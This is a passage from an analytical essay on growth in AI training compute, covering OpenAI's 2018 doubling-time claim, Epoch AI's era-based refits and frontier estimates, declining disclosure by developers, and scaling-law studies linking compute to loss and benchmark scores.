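Neural Architecture Search also steepens the trend line, at its later end. Its 22 petaflop/s-days cover the training of all 12,800 candidate networks, each of which took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, a third of AlexNet's total. Counting the whole search is defensible, since the search was the published result. But Amodei and Hernandez had said they were measuring the compute used to train a single model, and by that standard the point belongs slightly more than four orders of magnitude lower.

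Sevilla and colleagues tested how much the selection of systems mattered by refitting the trend over the same period with 31 systems instead of 15. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The doubling time rose to 4.5 months when they removed the seven largest systems, which they treated as a separate group, and to 5.7 months when they kept every system and extended the period to February 2022.

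OpenAI's number was therefore a fair description of the systems and years it covered, but there were too few data points to estimate the growth rate precisely. Even with twice the data, Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 2.8 to 6.2 months around their estimate of 3.7, which means that compute grew by a factor of about 4 to 20 a year. Most people who quoted the trend gave no range.

The rule also kept important work that needed only modest compute off the chart of the largest runs. OpenAI listed some of it in an appendix, and Amodei and Hernandez wrote that massive compute was "certainly not a requirement" for important results. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly every large language model since, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about as much as Seq2Seq had taken three years earlier. AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the Transformer, used about 20,000 times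 as much. The appendix also includes Adam, a training method that most developers went on to adopt, which took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days.

### GPT-3 against the trend

The first good test of the trend came in May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3. DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero 31 months earlier. At a 3.4-month doubling time, compute should have doubled about nine times since then, growing roughly 550-fold. The largest training run should have used about a million petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

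Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov (2021) added seven newer systems to OpenAI's list and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is just under two. In either case, the record had doubled at most once in a period when the trend predicted nine doublings, so the forecast was about 300 times too high.

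When a trend ends on an extreme case, later results are likely to fall short of the trend. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually expensive project for its time. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough estimates of $35 million for its training in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3's three years later. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. Some of AlphaGo Zero's record compute total was therefore due to doing something new with methods that DeepMind soon improved.

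AlphaGo Zero makes growth look very fast when it comes at the end of a trend and slow when it comes near the beginning. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020 because AlphaGo Zero was near the beginning of that trend. Sevilla and colleagues also looked at record-setting systems separately, but they advise against fitting lines to them because a few outliers tend to dominate the result. In their own data, the trend after 2015 is noticeably slower when it includes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master.

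If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for five more years, as Brockman forecast, it would have reached 205,000 times AlphaGo Zero's, or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than sixty times the largest training run Epoch AI had recorded by 2026, which was Grok 4's. On the 2018 trend, a run of Grok 4's size would have come in early 2021, but xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the record doubled about every eight months on average. That is still much faster than Moore's law, so Amodei and Hernandez were right that something had changed around 2012, though they overestimated how fast compute was growing.

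### Fast inputs and low returns

Most readers took the post to mean that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Brockman used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog, that it was at least as natural to conclude that powerful AI was further away than they had thought.

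Between 2012 and early 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled 18 times. Growth at the speed of Moore's law would have been about sevenfold, or fewer than three doublings. Someone who had a fair idea of how much AI had improved over that period, but had assumed compute grew at the slower rate, would have had to conclude that each doubling contributed less than a sixth as much as they had supposed. The faster growth is also harder to sustain. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress should slow down soon, and people should expect to be underwhelmed by how far AI has come when it does.

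Garfinkel thought of this pessimistic reading as something like the default, because people read rising inputs that way in other fields. Drug companies worry about "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that new drugs have kept arriving at a steady rate even though research spending has grown exponentially and the tools have improved. People don't see that growth in spending as a sign that a medical breakthrough is near. Garfinkel argued that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give a clear reason.

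Garfinkel considered one such reason himself. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to match the brain, then faster growth brings that moment closer, however much progress each doubling has produced so far. For this argument to work, the forecaster must estimate the threshold from evidence unrelated to current returns, show that compute will reach it before growth stalls, and show that that much compute is nearly enough to match the brain. Garfinkel doubted anyone could do all three convincingly. Even if someone could, the finding of faster growth would only cut the time to reach the threshold from, say, ten years to five, and would do little to change anyone's view of whether a threshold exists.

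*On AI and Compute* frames the disagreement with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either AI is more capable than it looked or its algorithms are worse. The post concedes that downgrading the algorithms is probably the right default, but leaves some room to revise capability upwards because nobody can measure it precisely. A reader asked what would follow if capability could be measured reliably. The author replied that Garfinkel would then be right, provided that researchers had known where AI stood on that measure, and how fast it was rising, before OpenAI published its chart.

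Both readings seem to me weak because forecasters had no trusted measure of output over long periods. They had turned to compute for that reason, and they couldn't tell whether the extra compute had produced a lot of progress or very little. Garfinkel's argument rests on people's impressions of progress, which may have underestimated it, and the optimists' argument rests on a threshold that nobody had observed. The chart did show that inputs were growing much faster than most people realised.

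The evidence on the slowdown Garfinkel expected is mixed. The record for training compute stalled after 2017, sooner than almost anyone had predicted, but the record holder was a Go program. Language models were using less compute, though the amount was still growing quickly, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all appeared during the stall. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for language models doubled every 4.8 months between 2009 and 2022, while for games they found no consistent trend.

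## How Epoch AI divided compute growth into eras

OpenAI based its 3.4-month doubling time on fifteen systems. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a record of 123 systems and fitted three trend lines to it. Epoch AI now maintains the record and has refitted the recent trend several times. This has become harder because the companies with the largest training runs have stopped describing them.

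### The 123 systems

To get onto the list, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable product. Citations take years to accumulate, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They acknowledged that the rules favour academic papers, papers in English, and systems that are large and recent.

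Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute much as OpenAI had, by counting operations or by multiplying chips by time. Many papers gave no details of the hardware. For those, the researchers often guessed the chip from the year of publication and assumed it ran at 10 percent of its rated speed, where OpenAI had assumed 33 percent. For the same chips and days, that gives less than a third of OpenAI's figure. A difference like this shifts the whole trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope, as long as the error stays about the same over time.

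Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. To estimate the uncertainty in the slopes, it randomly resampled the data a thousand times, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two.

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
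| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The estimate for the years before 2010 is based on 19 systems over 58 years. The date when growth sped up is debatable. Most accounts start deep learning with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips since at least 2006 and had built some about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Starting in 2012 instead changes the doubling time for regular-scale models only slightly, from 5.6 months to 5.7.

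### How they chose the large-scale models

The split after 2015 depends much more on interpretation. Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the chart and marked the systems that seemed unusually compute-hungry for their date, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Only afterwards did they look for a rule that would pick out the same systems. They used a Z-value, which measures how far a system stands from its contemporaries:

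Z = (log of the system's compute − average log compute of systems published within two years of it) ÷ standard deviation of those logs

Systems with a Z-value of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale.

The threshold for counting a system as large-scale is low. If the compute of all systems in a given period followed a single bell curve on a logarithmic axis, about 22 percent would exceed it. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 systems (24 percent) did, so the threshold would have picked out a group of about this size even if large-scale models weren't a separate kind of project.

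Other evidence is needed to show that large-scale models were really a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that training compute for the remaining models kept growing at about its old rate, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months after. They also cited large companies' spending, such as an estimated $12 million on DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2019. But they had no inside knowledge of why companies spent so much, and they described themselves as "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". They listed 13 systems, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably belong to either group.

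Changing the threshold for large-scale models has little effect on the growth rates. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 increases the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthens their compute doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The paper's tables list 16, 19 or 20 large-scale models, depending on the dates and filtering, with doubling times between 9.9 and 10.7 months.

The slower growth of the largest models is harder to believe as a long-term trend. If their compute started two orders of magnitude above that of ordinary models and doubled every 9.9 months, while that of ordinary models doubled every 5.7, ordinary models would catch up in about seven and a half years, around 2023. Ordinary models can't stay ahead of the largest ones, so the two rates had to converge at some point. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that the slowdown might be noise, but they also suggested other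 causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the engineering difficulty of very large runs, budget limits, and large models that companies hadn't made public.

### Two explanations for OpenAI's faster trend

Sevilla and colleagues offered two ways to reconcile their results with OpenAI's. Training compute may have followed a single trend, doubling roughly every four months until AlphaZero in December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or a separate group of very large models may have broken away from the main trend in late 2015, in which case Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line through a mixture of small early systems and large late ones. Compute for the large-scale models alone doubled every 3.0 months within the period OpenAI covered.

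Epoch AI preferred the explanation that split models into two groups, partly because the single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. The fitted lines also support it. The line through all models reaches about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, but the line for the following years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. If growth had only slowed, the second line would have started near where the first ended. The drop makes more sense if a few extraordinary projects, above all the Go programs, had pulled up the end of the first line.

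Forecasters could now project the next few years with a doubling time of either 5.7 or 9.9 months. Anyone interested in the most capable systems had reason to use the 9.9-month trend for the largest models, though it was based on the fewest data points.

### The 2024 update

In mid-2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. It also replaced the Z-value rule with its current top-ten definition of a frontier model.

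Adding a batch of small academic models to the database doesn't change a top-ten list. Under the Z-value rule, it lowers the average that a model is compared with, which can turn a middling model into a large-scale one. The length of the list matters little, since Epoch AI found growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year for every length from five to twenty. But on the same data, switching from the old rule to the new one raises the growth estimate for 2010 to 2024 from 3.7 to 5.3 times a year.

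| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with them | about 2018 – May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8–4.1 | 7.0 months |
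| Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. A bent line fitted the frontier data better than a straight one in all 1,000 random resamples. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

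The estimated slowdown depends on whether two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. Growth over the whole period is 5.3 times a year either way. But the two systems sit just before the bend, so including them raises the fitted line up to 2018 and lowers the growth rate afterwards from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than three. If the fitted line can jump as well as bend, the rates after the break are 4.4 with the two systems and 4.8 without them.

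Epoch AI left them out as unusual because DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, and most of the compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data. That was a reasonable basis for treating them as outliers in 2024. It is much weaker now, because developers have since started training their leading language models partly on data that the models generate by attempting problems.

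Epoch AI treated the fast early growth of language models as catching up, which can't continue indefinitely. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, but they started far below the largest game-playing and image systems. After GPT-3 reached the frontier in 2020, growth among the largest language models fell to about 5 times a year. For individual companies, Epoch AI found growth of 5 times a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 at Meta, with wide margins of error. OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone give 10.9 times a year, but there were only five of them, and the interval runs from 4 to 63.

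Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. That is a fair middle for the estimates in the table, but the newest data left the rate very uncertain. For notable models released after February 2022, when the earlier analysis ended, the estimate was 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, and the data were consistent with that but didn't establish it.

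### Working forward from GPT-3

To check its figure, Epoch AI asked whether growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 would have reached the training compute of the largest models of 2023. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and appeared in late May 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 2.8 years later, in March 2023.

At 4 times a year: 3 × 10²³ × 4^2.8 ≈ 3 × 10²³ × 49 ≈ 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 5 times a year: 3 × 10²³ × 5^2.8 ≈ 3 × 10²³ × 91 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

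Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two calculated values. For Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, the same calculation gives 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁵.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data Epoch AI used to derive the growth rates. Epoch AI also tested what someone could have predicted using only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Rounded to 3 and 7, these rates give a prediction for GPT-4 of about 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate of GPT-4's compute falls within this tenfold range, but so would that of a much smaller or larger model.

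The starting point matters just as much. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero, which used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, at 4 times a year gives a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, which is about fourteen times too high. GPT-3 works as a starting point because record training compute was back on the long-run trend by 2020.

Models released after the update provide a better test of Epoch AI's growth rates. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, just over five years after GPT-3. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest training run would have reached between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, near the bottom of that range, or growth of about 4.2 times a year since GPT-3. The rates Epoch AI had published a year earlier were therefore consistent with a later model, whereas OpenAI's 2018 trend had been badly wrong about later models.

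### The largest runs since Grok 4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and puts total growth among the leading models at about 10,000-fold. It now counts the top five models as leading, instead of the top ten. At fivefold a year, compute takes about 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, and would grow nearly 60,000-fold from January 2020 to November 2026. Unless the 10,000 is a very loose rounding, the trend line stops at models from around the end of 2025.

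In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. If the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have been more than six times as big by then, at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of the gap may be real, since companies have been putting compute into other things. OpenAI used less in the final run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Companies may also have done larger runs whose size isn't publicly known.

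Unofficial estimates put the 2026 models higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate is based on electricity supply. A site with 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform roughly 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Three months at 40 percent of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same figure for the largest models of 2026. If the figure is right, it fits growth of 4 times a year since GPT-3 and is well below what growth of 5 times a year would give. But it is an estimate of the compute a company with that much power could have used, and neither developer has confirmed it.

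Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is based on little evidence. Epoch AI started with what it knew about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. Its main source was xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so that many hours at full speed would come to nearly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies that the chips ran at a little under 60 percent of full speed. At the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical, the total would be between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

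### What companies no longer publish

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's parameter and token counts, so anyone could estimate its training compute. Leading companies now rarely publish these figures. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque.

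The effect is plain in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI marks only one of the totals, for Inflection-2, as coming directly from the developer's announcement. It rates nine estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models have no figure. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether another 22 models belong on the list.

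When the usual inputs are missing, estimators use whatever the company reveals. Anthropic's comments suggested that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI converted that into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded an estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale.

Missing compute estimates also affect the trend. A model without an estimate can't enter the top ten or the top five, so Epoch AI's chart shows the frontier only among models that someone has been able to estimate. Grok 4 may hold the record partly because xAI has been more open about its hardware than its rivals. If the largest undisclosed runs are bigger than the known ones, the measured growth rate is too low.

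The inclusion rules have changed as well. Epoch AI now also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop, so a model can qualify on cost alone. In 2022, "large-scale" meant unusually big for its time, but it now means any model above 10²³ FLOP, a fixed level that GPT-3 had already passed. Readers comparing charts from different years can easily mistake these changes in definition for changes in the trend.

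### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When Epoch AI has no information about a model's chips or cost, it sometimes estimates training compute from the model's performance, a procedure it calls imputation.

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of compute.
3. Take a model of unknown compute, find its score on the curve and read off the compute that goes with it.
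4. Repeat for every benchmark the model has taken and use the median.

To account for better methods, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 2024's leading models using curves fitted only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This gave estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true compute of models for which it was known and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, a smaller error than average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2 because the model scored as well as a typical model trained with more than four times its compute, and the method could not distinguish good engineering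 from a larger training run.

Because of that error, imputed figures can't be used to test whether compute predicts performance. Suppose the curve for some benchmark predicts that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP score 80 percent. If a company releases a model that scores 80 percent and reveals nothing else, the estimator enters 3 × 10²⁵ in the database. Anyone who later plots scores against compute will find this model exactly on the curve, however much compute the company used. Taking the median of many benchmarks makes the match looser, but the model still lands close to the curves that produced its estimate. Enough entries like this would make compute look like an excellent predictor of scores, and gains from better methods would show up as extra compute.

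The database records how Epoch AI arrived at each figure, so users can follow its advice and leave imputed ones out of such comparisons. Imputed values do less harm to growth trends. Epoch AI compared Chinese and other language models using data from January 2025 and found that compute grew 2.9 times a year in China from late 2021 and 4.8 times a year elsewhere. Adding imputed values for 11 important models made no noticeable difference to the results. But an imputed value assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the models on the curve, so a trend that relied heavily on such values would partly measure benchmark progress.

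The method also works worst for the newest models. Epoch AI didn't apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models on the curve and had probably benefited from better techniques, so the estimate would have been too high. It also didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose scores depend partly on how much computing they do while answering. Epoch AI leaves the estimate column blank for o1 and o3 but lists both as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, because OpenAI had enough chips and probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

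## What ties compute to capability

Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores only because the two have risen together across many models. Amodei and Hernandez had asserted this link without testing it. Starting in 2020, researchers tested it by training language models of many sizes and measuring how well each one predicted text.

Predicting text well takes knowledge. A model that often guesses the next word of a chemistry paper must have picked up some chemistry. Kaplan and colleagues noted that people can express and test most reasoning tasks in language. If more compute reliably improves prediction, it should improve many other abilities too.

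### Kaplan's power law

Researchers score a model's predictions with a number called the loss. For each token, they take the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 14 percent.

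Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they divided each compute budget in the best way they could find, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Loss, which measures error in predicting text, follows L = (C/C₀)^−0.05, where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could use small runs to estimate how well a large one would predict text. But returns diminish steeply, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

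The power law had to fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas for compute and for data contradict each other at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

### How to spend a compute budget

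The same number of FLOP can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and training it on only about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's larger Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

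Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should then be about 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much text. By their estimate, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

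"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how they estimated the results of short runs. They had used measurements taken partway through longer runs. Developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss further, so a measurement taken partway through a longer run shows a higher loss than a completed short run would reach. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than those in the later paper, many under 100 million parameters.

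Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Chinchilla's training method and mix of text also differed slightly from Gopher's, so the new balance of parameters and text may not account for the whole gap.

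This result complicates the use of compute as an indicator, because two models with the same count ended up almost eight points apart. The count compares models fairly only if their developers used compute about equally well, and developers no longer all have the same goal. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Some developers train small models far past that ratio because small models are cheap to run. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on more than 20,000 tokens per parameter.

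### What ten times the compute does to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that improves on the simple power law by allowing for the unpredictability of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The other two terms are the added loss from the model's limited size, which shrinks as N grows, and from limited training, which shrinks as D grows.

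Hoffmann and colleagues' published values for the five constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots on one of the original paper's charts. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. One of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla's ratio. Its values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

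Putting Chinchilla's size and data into this formula, and then multiplying both by √10 for each tenfold increase in compute, gives the following.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

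The first tenfold increase cuts the loss by only 2.7 percent. The typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, while a perfect predictor would reach 16.2. The improvement is much larger as a share of what was left to gain, since the two penalties together fall by a third. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in it could significantly improve quality.

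These figures are extrapolations. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the constants depend on the text DeepMind used. The correction doesn't change the size of the effect much, though, because the original constants give a fall of 3.5 percent.

### Why a lower loss doesn't settle a score

The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, most of which is unrelated to any particular task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test documents, but scored worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

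The way a test is scored also affects how progress looks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns no marks unless all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden leap in the score. Kaplan and colleagues similarly warned that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They also left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

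Scores can still be predictable from compute when the method of training stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to FLOP:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of two percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. The paper argues that predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score is less accurate, because the errors from the two steps add up.

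But the constants A and α differ for every benchmark, so a FLOP count predicts a score only after someone has tested smaller models, trained the same way, on that benchmark. Their largest runs took only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute.

### The evidence across real models

Forecasters needed a link between compute and capability that held for models from different companies and years. Epoch AI assumed this link in a 2024 article, which estimated that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. It also estimated that greater scale had produced about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models, and it called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". The article measures only how fast compute has grown and doesn't compare compute with any other predictor.

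Capability and compute both rise steadily over time, so a model's release date would also predict its score quite well. Compute is worth counting only if it predicts differences in score between models released at about the same time.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated the training compute of each with the rule of six. They left out reasoning models, whose scores depend on compute that the estimate omits. For the rest, they related compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, controlling for the developer and for which of three periods the model was released in.

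With developer and period held fixed, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) by 2.2, a rise of 0.79 in their natural logarithm. A model that scored 30 percent would rise to about 49 percent, and one that scored 50 percent to about 69 percent.

Compute predicts scores among models of the same period, and the effect is large. But it accounts for only 32 percent of the variation in scores across the whole sample and 45 percent among the 122 models from ten major developers. The 32 percent figure probably understates compute's influence. Most models on the leaderboard that supplied the data are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each version its base model's token count, so compute can't explain any difference in scores between versions of the same base model.

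### How much of the frontier is scale

The study's most quoted finding is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to scale, more than the entire gain, and subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

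This comparison depends on a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has never published. For large closed models, the researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledged are very uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, is one-eighth of the GPT-4.5 figure.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and the contribution of scale falls to 1.5, still more than any other factor. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the rule of six gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion active parameters, and counting only those gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eighteen times less. At the study's own rate, the increase in compute from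 Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 would then contribute less than 0.5, which is smaller than the 0.7 they attribute to methods shared across the industry. Refitting the whole model could change these numbers, but the claim that scale explains nearly everything at the frontier is weaker than it looks.

The same problem affects another important result. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median of compute, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the lower half and by only 0.47 in the upper half. A model scoring 50 percent would rise to 75 percent in the first case and to 62 percent in the second. A developer above the median would need more than 200 times the compute to get the gain that ten times the compute brings below it.

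Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but so would random errors in the compute estimates, which flatten the fitted line. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the upper half. Either way, a forecaster who applied the average slope to the largest models would overestimate the gain from the next increase in compute.

### What the developer effects show

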